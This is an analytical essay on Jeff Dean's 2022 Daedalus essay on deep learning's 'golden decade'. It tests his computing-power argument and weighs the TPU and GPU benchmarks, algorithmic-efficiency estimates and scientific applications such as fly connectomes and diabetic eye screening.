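# Jeff Dean's 2022 essay "A Golden Decade of Deep Learning"

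## The essay and its claim that neural networks lacked computing power

Jeff Dean's essay *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* is about why artificial intelligence advanced so quickly between about 2011 and 2021. It appeared in spring 2022 in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (volume 151, issue 2). Dean argues that the field advanced mostly because computers became fast enough, engineers then built chips specifically for deep learning, and free software let many more people take part. The essay also surveys applications and proposes a single system that could perform millions of tasks.

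Dean was then a Google Senior Fellow and the senior vice president for Google Research. He had co-founded Google Brain, the company's deep learning group, in 2011, and he became chief scientist of the merged Google DeepMind in 2023 (Cai, *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, Reuters). In August 2026 he left Google to found Discovery Loop with three colleagues. Google's chief executive confirmed the move in a staff note quoted in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Discovery Loop aims to build AI that solves problems in machine learning, science and engineering. In December, Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that the company had raised $1.2 billion.

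The *Daedalus* issue was the journal's first on AI since 1988. Its guest editor, James Manyika, gathered 25 essays in ten sections, half on the development of AI and half on its effects on society. Manyika recalls in his introduction, *Getting AI Right* (2022), that the philosopher Hilary Putnam used the 1988 issue to ask why the journal did not wait "until AI achieves something".

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called parameters, or weights, adds up the results and passes the sum on, usually after one more simple step. The parameters determine what the network does, and a computer sets them through training. It runs the network on an example, compares the output with the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a great many examples. Inference is the use of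 the trained network on new inputs. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers.

Training a large neural network takes a lot of computation because more parameters mean more arithmetic per example, and a larger network generally needs more examples too. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, describe this computation as proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples.

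The essay has these parts:

- a short history of AI from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which gave the field its start, with Dean's claim about computing power
- hardware and software: graphics chips (GPUs), Google's own chips (TPUs), and free libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch
- a paragraph on the growth of research
- a survey of applications, by far the longest part, from brain mapping and cancer screening to flood warnings, robots and image generation
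- the proposal for one model that performs many tasks
- a few paragraphs on responsible development, and a conclusion

### Older than its date

Much of this material predates 2022. Dean gave a lecture on 30 June 2021 under nearly the same title, *A Golden Decade of Advances in Computing Driven by Deep Learning*, and its abstract opens with the same two sentences as the essay's.

The more important forerunner is *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (Dean, 2019), a companion paper to Dean's keynote at the 2020 International Solid-State Circuits Conference, a conference of chip designers. Dean took the essay's section on the future of machine learning from this paper almost word for word. In one of the few changes, the *Daedalus* version drops circuit design, computer networking and compilers from the list of skills that the proposed system would demand,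 and adds fairness and interpretability. The forecast therefore dates from 2019, which matters when comparing it with later events.

The figures on research output come from the same 2019 paper. According to Dean, researchers posted more than 32 times as many machine learning papers in 2018 as in 2009 on arXiv, a website where scientists share papers before journals have reviewed them. That is a doubling about every 1.8 years. Dean adds that more than a hundred such papers "now" appear each day, with no sign of slowing, but "now" means 2019 because the sentence also appears in the earlier paper. These counts show how active the field was, but they are a weak guide to how much it discovered.

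### A million times more computing

In 1990, as an undergraduate at the University of Minnesota, Dean wrote a thesis on training neural networks on several processors at once. He hoped that 64 processors in place of one would let the networks take on more interesting problems. The essay's central argument begins from the failure of that hope:

1. Neural networks were already the right abstraction for building intelligent machines in 1990. They did well on toy problems and poorly on real ones.
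2. What they lacked was size, and larger networks needed more computing power.
3. The amount needed was about a million times what the computers of 1990 offered, where Dean had hoped for 64 times.
4. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, supplied that amount from about 2008, and neural networks then began their rise.

The history of the field mostly supports Dean's claim that neural networks lacked computing power. Many of the key ideas date from the 1960s to the 1990s, as Dean notes in the 2019 paper, decades before the results came. Thompson and colleagues quote Frank Rosenblatt, who built some of the earliest neural networks, warning in 1960 that as connections multiply, the burden on an ordinary computer "soon becomes excessive". They also compared published image classifiers and found that computing power accounted for 71% of the variation in performance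 on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Halving the remaining error took more than 5,000 times as much computing. This is a correlation, and teams with more computing power may also have had better methods, but the result would be surprising if computing power were only a minor factor.

Dean's figure of a million is harder to assess because he cites no source for it and does not say whether he means the speed of a machine or the total arithmetic in a training run.

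The role of Moore's law can be tested with numbers from Dean's 2019 paper, which gives the historical rates for general-purpose processors. Their performance doubled every 1.5 years from 1985 to 2003 and every 2 years from 2003 to 2010. From 1990 to 2008 that makes

2^(13/1.5) × 2^(5/2) ≈ 406 × 5.7 ≈ 2,300.

A million is about 435 times 2,300, so the remaining factor of about 435 has to come from somewhere else. Even at the faster rate, sustained without a break, a million-fold gain would have taken 30 years, from 1990 to 2020.

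Independent evidence from Thompson and colleagues supports the same conclusion. By one measure, hardware improved about 50,000-fold in the decades after the 1960s, well short of a million-fold even over a longer period than Dean's. They quote a description of the deep learning models of 2009, a year after Dean's date, as "too slow for large-scale applications". In their account, the turning point came when researchers moved the work to GPUs, which made it 5 to 15 times faster at first and more than 35 times faster by 2012. That year, the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet contest after five to six days of training on two GPUs.

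These numbers give a total close to Dean's million, though for 2012. Processors had become about 4,600 times faster by 2010. A 35-fold gain from GPUs raises that to about 160,000, and a second GPU doubles it to about 320,000. A longer training run could cover the remaining factor of three, depending on how long one assumes a run lasted in 1990. This rough arithmetic suggests that a million is a reasonable order of magnitude, but that "thanks to Moore's law" is an incomplete explanation. Faster processors account for between three and four of the six factors of ten. Most of the rest came from doing many calculations in parallel, as the student thesis had proposed.

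Dean could fairly answer that GPUs also owe their power to shrinking transistors, and he does credit GPUs, both in the 2019 paper and a page later in the essay. That answer is weaker for the "golden decade" itself. By 2019, Dean reported that general-purpose processors could be expected to double in performance only every 20 years. Meanwhile, the computing used in the largest systems grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019, according to Thompson and colleagues, who attribute much of this to running more machines for longer. For decades before that, the cost of training the largest networks had stayed roughly level, because computing became cheaper as fast as networks grew. After 2012, the cost rose too. Willingness to spend more therefore belongs among the causes of the golden decade, but the essay doesn't mention it.

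### Data and algorithms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three inputs to progress at the frontier of AI: computing, data and algorithms. In his abstract, Dean gives two reasons for the golden decade, specialised hardware and open-source software, and Google was a leading producer of both. He mentions larger data sets in a parenthesis and "research advances" at the start of a sentence about the number of papers, but gives neither any weight as a cause.

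Manyika, introducing the same issue, does give weight to data, saying that machine learning benefited from the mass of material that the growth of the internet made available. The obvious example is ImageNet, which dates from 2009. Its contest gave entrants a million colour images sorted into 1,000 categories. A system's error rate was the share of test images whose correct label was not among its five best guesses. Dean's 2019 paper gives the results. The winning error rate was 26% in 2011, with image features designed by hand. AlexNet cut it to 16% in 2012, almost every team switched to neural networks the next year, and by 2017 the rate was 2.3%. A person who had practised for about 20 hours had an error rate of just over 5%.

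A researcher in 1990 with a computer from 2012 would have had no such collection to train on. Using more data also required faster computers. Thompson and colleagues quote a passage saying that the slow machines of 2009 forced researchers to use smaller networks or fewer examples. Data and computing power were both scarce, so it makes little sense to single out either as the obstacle.

Progress in algorithms is easier to measure. Researchers usually fix a level of performance and track how much computing a network needs to reach it each year. If the amount falls, the algorithms have improved. In an early estimate, Hernandez and Brown found that efficiency on a fixed vision task doubled every 16 months, and *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses this as its historical rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites faster rates.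 Erdil and Besiroglu found in 2022 that the computing needed for ImageNet halved every 9 months, and a 2024 estimate for language models was 8.4 months.

The newest work lowers the estimate, or at least changes what it means. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on individual innovations. Most gave small gains, less than tenfold combined. The large gains came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with transformers, the design behind today's language models, and from dividing the training budget better between model size and amount of data. Both changes give larger gains as computing power increases. In a later post, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates progress at about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed.

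The last column below extends each rate over ten years, the length of Dean's decade.

| Estimate | Measured on | Computing needed halves every | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | a fixed vision task | 16 months | about 180-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet | 9 months (95% interval 4 to 25) | about 10,000-fold |
| 2024 estimate | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | about 20,000-fold |
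| Gundlach | fixed data and model size | about 18 months | about 110-fold |

The estimates vary enormously, and their intervals are wide. For ImageNet, they run from a 28-fold gain in ten years to a billion-fold one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that the estimates rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that much of what researchers have counted as better algorithms may really be better data. That would strengthen the case for data and weaken the case for algorithms, but Dean's explanation would be just as incomplete. None of these figures covers 1990 to 2008, so they are relevant to his golden decade but much less to why neural networks took so long to succeed.

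Even so, a gain of a hundredfold or more is too large to leave out of an explanation of the decade. Computing probably still explains more of the progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an earlier analysis in which raw computing grew by seven orders of magnitude over a decade, while algorithms added a little more than four. For language models at the frontier, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that training computing grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements that developers share added a 7.5-fold gain, although individual developers' private methods make a further difference of up to 61-fold.

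The finding that the big algorithmic gains depend on scale also supports Dean's claim. If transformers help much more on large machines than on small ones, then part of the progress that older estimates attributed to algorithms was due to computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with a simple model. The conventional assumption is C = A × T, where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the computing used in training, so better algorithms help equally at any scale. In an extreme alternative, C equals A × T only while T is larger than A. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T², and better algorithms add nothing until T increases.

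The same work also offers a different reading of the evidence. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large machines because they had large machines. If computing power had stayed fixed, they might have looked for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some university groups do today. If so, the million-fold shortfall of 1990 partly reflects the methods researchers went on to develop, and other methods might have needed less computing.

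## Chips and software made for neural networks

Much of the computing power of the golden decade came from accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks faster than a general-purpose processor (CPU). In his 2019 paper, Dean gives three reasons why such chips are worth building:

- Neural networks tolerate reduced precision, which means that they still work when the computer stores each number with fewer bits.
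- Almost all their work consists of a few operations on vectors and dense matrices, which are tables of numbers with few zeros.
- They don't need much of the circuitry that makes ordinary programs fast, such as branch predictors, which guess what a program will do next.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters. Running it on one example takes a million multiplications and about as many additions, in a fixed order. The chip therefore doesn't need a branch predictor, and a designer can use that space for more multipliers. Dean compares such chips to the signal processors that engineers built for telecommunications from the 1980s on. Those processors had narrow uses, whereas a chip for neural networks can handle speech, images, translation and many other tasks.

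### Fewer bits per number

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits set the range of possible sizes, and the mantissa bits hold the digits. To multiply two numbers, a circuit multiplies their mantissas much as in long multiplication, by adding shifted rows. If the format stores M mantissa bits and leaves a leading 1 unwritten, this takes about (M+1) × (M+1) small adding circuits.

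| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits (M) | Adders, (M+1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 32-bit | 8 | 23 | 576 |
| Standard 16-bit | 5 | 10 | 121 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 64 |

Google's engineers devised bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, to compress numbers sent between machines, and later built it into their chips. It has the same range as the 32-bit format, up to about 3 × 10³⁸, while the standard 16-bit format stops at 65,504. It rounds more coarsely than either. Between 1 and 2, its values are 1/128 apart, so 1.001 becomes 1. According to Dean, this suits deep learning, which depends more on range than on precision.

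A bfloat16 multiplier needs a ninth as many adders as a 32-bit one. Adders are only part of a chip, so this doesn't make the chip nine times faster. Shorter numbers also take less time and energy to move to and from memory, which often matters more than the reduction in adders.

Inference can use even simpler arithmetic. After training, engineers can convert the parameters to 8-bit integers, a step called quantization. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that multiplying 8-bit integers takes 1/6 of the energy and chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers, and that addition takes 1/13 of the energy and 1/38 of the area.

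### How much faster were GPUs?

GPUs were designed to draw images, but they became the first widely used accelerators. Dean cites two early results. In 2004, Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung ran a neural network almost 20 times faster on a GPU. A few years later, Rajat Raina and colleagues reported that some unsupervised learning algorithms, which learn from unlabeled examples, ran up to 72.6 times faster on a GPU than the best CPU version.

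Researchers at Intel, which makes CPUs, disputed figures of this size. In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (2010), Lee, Kim and colleagues carefully tuned code for 14 common computing tasks on both an Nvidia GTX280 GPU and an Intel Core i7 CPU. The GPU was only 2.5 times faster on average, and the CPU was faster on two tasks. The researchers argued that many earlier studies had compared optimised GPU code with unoptimised CPU code, or a powerful GPU with a laptop processor.

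A blogger, mrb, objected in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth* that the comparison used a two-year-old GPU and a recent CPU. Nvidia's spokesman Andy Keane complained, in Tom's Hardware's *Intel: GPUs Only 14x Faster Than CPUs*, that it was unclear what code Intel had run. That complaint is weak, since Lee and colleagues list the tasks, the chips and the software libraries. Keane made a better point when he called it a myth that any developer can easily get good performance from a CPU with several cores. The Intel team left out the time needed to move data to the GPU, and this favoured the GPU.

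None of the 14 tasks was a neural network. The closest was dense matrix multiplication, where the GPU reached 364 billion operations a second and the CPU 94 billion, a ratio of 3.9. The GPU's theoretical peak arithmetic speed was at most about nine times the CPU's, so a 70-fold gain on chips like these would probably be due largely to inefficient CPU code. A fourfold gain from a cheap graphics card was still valuable, and researchers without Intel's skill at tuning CPU code could gain more.

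### DistBelief and the cat network

Google first tried to get more computing power by using many ordinary machines. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) described DistBelief, software that trained one neural network on thousands of CPU cores. The team chose CPUs partly because a GPU of the time had less than 6 gigabytes of memory, and training slowed down badly when a model didn't fit in it.

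DistBelief divided the work in two ways. It could split a single network across machines, each of which computed some of the units. It could also run many copies of the network at once on different parts of the data. In the second case, each copy repeated this cycle:

1. It fetched the current parameters from a central store, itself spread over many machines.
2. It ran a small batch of examples and worked out how each parameter should change to reduce the error.
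3. It sent those changes back, and the store applied them without waiting for the other copies.

A copy therefore usually worked with slightly outdated parameters. Dean and colleagues admitted there was little theory to show this was safe, but it worked well in practice, and one broken machine no longer delayed the rest.

A speech recognition network with 42 million parameters ran only 2.2 times faster when split across eight machines than on one, because the machines spent time communicating and waiting for each other. Using both methods together, a cluster trained the network to the same accuracy in less than a tenth of the time a GPU needed.

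*Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) describes the most famous product of DistBelief, a network that Quoc Le and colleagues trained on random, unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. The network learned to reconstruct each image from its own responses, with a penalty that kept most responses small. After training, some units responded strongly to human faces, human bodies or cats. When the researchers then trained the network to name objects, it reached 15.8% accuracy on a version of ImageNet with 20,000 categories, a 70% relative improvement over the previous best.

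Dean writes that this network was about 100 times larger than earlier ones. The DistBelief paper gives a factor of 30 for its largest network.

Google's experiment used 1,000 machines with 16,000 cores in total. In 2013, a team from Stanford and Nvidia repeated it on three machines with four GPUs each, training a similar network of 1.8 billion parameters in a couple of days (Coates, Huval and colleagues, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, 2013). Andrew Ng worked on both projects.

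The replication also gives a better idea of what "recognising cats" meant. The team showed every unit a set of labelled photographs and looked for the one whose response best separated, say, faces from everything else. So although the training used no labels, finding the cat unit did. These are the accuracies of the best units:

| Object | Guessing | 1.8 billion parameters | 11 billion parameters |
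|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Upper bodies | 64.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 64.7% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

The face unit is impressive, but the cat unit is only about eight points better than guessing. The team's larger network, trained on 16 machines, did worse on all three. Coates and colleagues suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms. For this task at least, more computing power alone didn't help, which doesn't fit well with Dean's view that size was the main thing neural networks lacked.

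The replication strengthens Dean's argument about hardware, but it took a lot of skill. With ordinary network cables, copying the parameters between machines would have taken at least eight seconds for a calculation that took milliseconds, so the team bought much faster connections. Their first GPU code ran at 300 billion operations a second on chips capable of more than a trillion. They then changed the network, grouping units that looked at the same part of the image so that the work became a series of dense matrix multiplications. That raised the speed to between 700 and 885 billion operations a second. Researchers were already adapting networks to suit the chips, as well as designing chips to suit the networks.

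### The first TPU

Google began to design its own chip because its engineers estimated in 2013 that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks behind it would require the company to double its data centres. Google decided to buy GPUs for training and build a chip for inference that would aim for ten times the performance of GPUs at the same cost. It took 15 months to design and deploy the first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which entered service in 2015.

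Its main part is a grid of 256 × 256 = 65,536 multipliers for 8-bit integers. Each can do one multiplication and one addition in every cycle, and the chip runs at 700 million cycles a second, so its peak speed is

65,536 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations a second.

The parameters stay in the grid while the inputs flow in from the left. Each cell multiplies the input by its parameter, adds the result to a running sum and passes the sum to a neighbouring cell. This arrangement, called a systolic design, saves energy because reading from a large memory takes much more power than arithmetic, and the chip reads each input once and uses it many times. Control circuits take up only 2% of the chip.

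Jouppi and colleagues, including Dean, tested the TPU on six networks that represented 95% of the inference work in Google's data centres. They compared it with an Intel Haswell CPU and one of the two chips on an Nvidia K80 graphics card, both in use at Google at the time. The averages below are weighted by how much Google used each network.

| Network | TPU speed relative to CPU | TPU speed relative to GPU |
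|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, first | 41.0 | 16.7 |
| Fully connected, second | 18.5 | 60.0 |
| LSTM, first | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| LSTM, second | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Image network, first | 40.3 | 25.4 |
| Image network, second | 71.0 | 26.3 |
| Weighted average | 29.2 | 15.3 |

The well-known claim that the TPU was "15 to 30 times faster" combines two averages, about 15 times the speed of the GPU and about 30 times the speed of the CPU. On individual networks, the TPU's advantage over the GPU ranged from none to 60-fold.

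The figure of 30 to 80 times more operations per watt excludes the power used by the server that each accelerator plugs into. Including it reduces the TPU's lead to 14 to 16 times over the GPU and 17 to 34 times over the CPU. Both ways of counting are defensible, but a company running the chips also pays for the server's electricity.

Limits on response time explain part of the gap. For one of the networks, the developers required 99% of answers to arrive within 7 milliseconds. CPUs and GPUs are most efficient with large batches of requests, but collecting a large batch takes time. Under this limit, the GPU reached 37% of its maximum speed and the CPU 42%, while the TPU reached 80%.

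The TPU spent much of its time on four of the six networks waiting for parameters to arrive from memory. It reached only about 3% of its peak speed on the second LSTM. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that giving the TPU the K80's faster type of memory would have roughly tripled its performance.

Nvidia objected that Google had compared its TPU with an old GPU, the K80. Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president of accelerated computing, said in The Next Platform's *Does Google's TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?* that the K80's design dated from 2009, before research on deep learning with GPUs had begun. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google's TPU* reported that Nvidia's newer P40 was, by the company's own figures, up to 26 times faster than the K80 and about twice as fast as the TPU.

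Google replied that the P40 did not exist in early 2015, when the TPU entered service. That is a fair defence of the test, but it means the result applies only to the chips of that time. The P40 was also rated at 250 watts, against the TPU's 75. If the P40 really was twice as fast, the TPU still did about 1.7 times as much work per watt on an older manufacturing process, which is a useful lead but far less than 30-fold.

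The CPU comparison has a similar problem, because Jouppi and colleagues ran the CPU with floating-point numbers. The one network they converted to 8-bit integers ran about 3.5 times faster. If the others had gained as much, the TPU's lead in performance per watt would have dropped from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

Neither correction weakens Dean's general argument much. Nvidia closed the gap largely by adding 8-bit arithmetic to its own chips, which is the kind of specialisation Dean recommends. HEXUS reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed in his reply that practical AI needs accelerators. The evidence supports using special circuits for neural networks, but it doesn't show that a company must design its own chip to get them.

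Training is a harder problem for chip designers because training a model on one chip would take weeks or months. Google therefore connected its second- and third-generation TPUs in groups called pods. Both generations used the bfloat16 number format. A third-generation pod joined 1,024 chips in a grid and could perform more than 100 quadrillion operations a second at its peak.

Specialised chips also carry a risk, because their designers must guess what neural networks will look like two to five years ahead. Designing and installing a chip takes 18 to 24 months, and it then has to remain useful for at least three years. Dean discusses this risk in the 2019 paper but not in the essay. In 2016, LSTMs made up 29% of the TPU's work. Transformers, which replaced them in language processing, appeared the next year, but they also consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so TPUs remained useful.

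### What a framework does

The other half of Dean's explanation is free software frameworks, which are libraries for writing and training neural networks. The programmer describes the network in a few lines, and the framework runs it on whatever chip is available. The framework also uses automatic differentiation to work out how to adjust the network's parameters.

Take a network with a single parameter w, which should turn the input x into the output y. Its error is one line of code:

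`error = (w*x - y)**2`

Suppose that w = 2, x = 3 and y = 10. The framework first computes the error and records each step:

1. w × x = 6
2. 6 − 10 = −4
3. (−4)² = 16

It then goes back through the steps and applies the chain rule from calculus. The derivative of the square is 2 × (−4) = −8. The subtraction leaves this unchanged, and the multiplication by x turns it into −8 × 3 = −24. For small increases in w, the error therefore falls by about 24 times the increase. Increasing w from 2 to 2.24 reduces the error from 16 to about 10.8.

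Anyone can work out the derivative by hand for a network with one parameter. The same backward pass computes all the derivatives at once, even for a billion parameters, and the programmer can change the network without working out new formulas.

Dean traces software frameworks from Torch, which dates from the early 2000s, through Theano (2010), which had automatic differentiation, to Google's TensorFlow (2015), PyTorch (2016) and JAX (2018). He writes that their importance "cannot be overstated" and reports more than 50 million downloads of TensorFlow. Downloads are a poor measure of influence because one user or automated system can download a package many times. The work of Coates and colleagues is better evidence, because they had to write their own GPU code and their own system for moving data between machines. They hoped that someone would package such solutions as a library, as frameworks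 later did.

Dean praises TensorFlow in the essay, but *Pathways* (Barham, Chowdhery et al., 2022), a paper he co-wrote at about the same time, argues that the design of TensorFlow's first version makes it "practically infeasible" to use for "contemporary or future ML workloads". TensorFlow's designers had assumed a single, fairly small group of accelerators. A central program sent instructions to every machine over the data centre's network, which is typically about ten times slower than the connection inside a machine. TensorFlow also kept a record of each link between pieces of a calculation, so two consecutive steps that each ran in 2,000 pieces could create 2,000 × 2,000 = 4 million links.

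Barham and colleagues' criticism of TensorFlow contradicts Dean's praise less than it seems to. They were writing about very large models on thousands of chips, while Dean was praising a tool that also runs on phones and in web browsers. They criticised only the first version and reused parts of TensorFlow in their own system, though they concentrated on JAX for their experiments. Still, Dean's essay does not mention that Google's researchers had found serious limits in TensorFlow.

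PyTorch has since become the usual choice for research, and Google trains its Gemini models with JAX. TensorFlow is still available but no longer has the central place Dean gave it.

### Chips after 2022

Dean wrote that 16 bits were generally enough for training and that inference could use 8 or even 4. Training has since moved below 16 bits too. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a 671-billion-parameter language model. DeepSeek used 8-bit floating-point numbers for most of the matrix multiplications in training and kept higher precision for a few sensitive parts. In 2025, Nvidia's researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model largely in a 4-bit format and got results close to those of 8-bit training.

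By the formula in Dean's 2019 paper, a multiplier needs 64 adders for bfloat16, 16 for an 8-bit format with three mantissa bits, and four for a 4-bit format with one mantissa bit. Numbers this short have very little range, so small groups of them share a scaling factor. The essay was right about reduced precision but too cautious about its use in training.

Google has kept developing TPUs, and in April 2025 it announced Ironwood, the seventh generation. Each chip can perform up to about 4,600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly 50 times as many as the first TPU. Up to 9,216 chips can work together in one pod.

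The start-ups Dean named had mixed results. Intel bought Nervana in 2016 but dropped its chips in 2020 in favour of those from Habana Labs, which it had also bought. SoftBank bought Graphcore in 2024. Cerebras and SambaNova were still selling their own systems in 2025, but Nvidia remained by far the largest seller of AI chips. Specialised hardware succeeded as Dean expected, though mostly at the GPU maker Nvidia and a few very large companies.

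## Applications in science and health, and what the essay says about harm

Dean claims that faster chips and free software let machine learning speed up work across many sciences. The essay covers neuroscience, molecular biology, health care, weather and climate, robotics, accessibility, education, art and music, training methods that protect privacy, language, and computer system design. It gives most fields a paragraph or two and few numbers, but four of the examples are specific enough to check.

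### A map of the fly brain

A connectome is a map of a brain's neurons and the synapses that connect them. To make one, researchers photograph the brain in extremely thin layers with an electron microscope, align the images, trace every neuron through them and mark the synapses. People once traced neurons by hand, and Dean recalls that tracing about 300 neurons of a worm took ten years. Google's software now does most of the tracing with a neural network that starts from one pixel and finds all the others belonging to the same cell. People then correct its mistakes.

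Dean wrongly says that researchers used such methods in 2020 to map "an entire fly brain". The source in his note is about the "hemibrain", which Scheffer, Xu and colleagues (2020) describe in *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* as a portion of the central brain with about 25,000 neurons. A few sentences later, Dean says a fly has 100,000 neurons. Michał Januszewski, who wrote the blog post that Dean cites, now calls the 2020 map "half a female fruit fly brain" (Januszewski and Jain, *A connectomics milestone*, 2026).

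A consortium led by Princeton and Cambridge published the first map of a whole adult fly brain in October 2024, in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024). The consortium used different images and software, and volunteers helped with the corrections. Google and the Janelia research campus then completed a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) described it in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, which the journal *Cell* published in September 2026.

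| Map | Part covered | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Scheffer and colleagues, 2020 | part of the central brain, female | about 25,000 |
| Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024 | whole brain, female | 139,255 |
| Berg and colleagues, 2025 | whole brain and nerve cord, male | 166,691 |

Dean is right on the larger point that machine learning made such maps feasible, but they still take a lot of human work. Correcting the hemibrain map took more than 50 person-years, a rate of at most 500 neurons per person-year. Correcting the male fly map took about 44 person-years, a rate of 3,800 neurons per person-year. That is nearly an eightfold improvement in five years, though the two teams may have counted slightly differently.

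The rate achieved for the male fly is too slow for the mouse, which Dean names as the next goal. At that rate, the mouse's 70 million neurons would take about 18,000 person-years. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, but Princeton University (2025) announced a map of half a billion connections in the mouse's visual system, and Google Research is working on a region that makes up 2–3% of the brain.

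### Inherited cancer variants

A DNA sequencing machine reads a genome in short fragments and makes errors. Software lines the fragments up against a reference genome and, wherever they differ from it, must determine whether the person has a variant or the machine misread. DeepVariant, Google's free tool for this, turns the fragments at each of these places into an image and classifies it with a neural network.

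Dean credits a Dana-Farber Cancer Institute study with a 14% gain in "diagnostic yield", and says that the variants it found lead to prostate cancer and melanoma. Saud AlDubayan and colleagues published the study in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2020. They ran DeepVariant and a standard method on the same data from 2,367 patients and counted the patients in whom each method found a disease-causing variant. Dana-Farber's *Form of Artificial Intelligence Proves Superior in Identifying Inherited Cancer-Related DNA Variants* (2021) gives the counts:

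| Patients | Standard method | DeepVariant | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,072 with prostate cancer | 182 | 198 | 9% |
| 1,295 with melanoma | 74 | 93 | 26% |
| All 2,367 | 256 | 291 | 14% |

The 14% is a relative gain. It amounts to 35 more patients, or 1.5% of those tested, and most of the benefit was in melanoma.

Dean gives the correct number but misdescribes the variants. The researchers searched 118 genes that predispose people to cancer in general. Several patients, for example, had variants linked to ovarian cancer that the standard method missed, and doctors strongly recommend that people with those variants have their ovaries removed at a certain age. Dean (2021) had already made the same mistake in *Looking Back at 2020, and Forward to 2021*, in almost the same sentence. Google Health correctly describes the result as disease-causing variants in 14% more individuals.

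The result could matter a lot to those 35 people, but the researchers did not know whether finding more variants improved patients' health. They also used convenience samples, meaning patients whose data were at hand, and about 80% of these patients had European ancestry, Physician's Weekly reports. DeepVariant remains widely used, according to *Rethinking DeepVariant* (2026), and in October 2025 Google released DeepSomatic, a related tool for finding variants in cancer cells (Buntz, *Google's DeepSomatic AI achieves 98% accuracy in cancer mutation detection*, 2025).

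### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. Treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular eye photographs and someone to read them. Dean writes, without citing a source, that neural networks diagnose the disease "generally on par with human ophthalmologists".

The obvious source is a 2016 Google study by Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. They trained a network on 128,175 retinal photographs graded by 54 doctors, then compared its answers on new photographs with the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists. On the larger test set, at one setting, the network correctly identified 90.3% of the cases that needed a specialist and 98.1% of those that did not. About 7.8% of the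 photographs showed a case that needed a specialist, so in 1,000 photographs the network would miss about 8 of 78 such cases and raise about 18 false alarms.

This supports Dean's sentence, but the main results cover only photographs good enough to grade. This limit mattered in Thailand, where Google's researchers watched nurses use the system in 11 clinics. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly. Patients with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong, and slow internet connections held up the queue. The paper came out two years before Dean's essay, which doesn't mention it.

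Later field results were better. Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites, and the system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the photographs. In India, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a sample of 4,537 patients from a programme that had screened about 600,000. The system detected 97% of the most severe cases.

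An accurate system does not necessarily benefit patients, and a randomised trial is better evidence of whether it does. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an AI eye exam during an ordinary clinic visit or to the usual referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed the exam within six months, compared with 22% of the others. The system came from a competitor of Google, and the AI group did better because patients didn't need a second appointment, not because the system read photographs better than a doctor. The trial was too small and too short to show whether the AI exams prevented vision loss.

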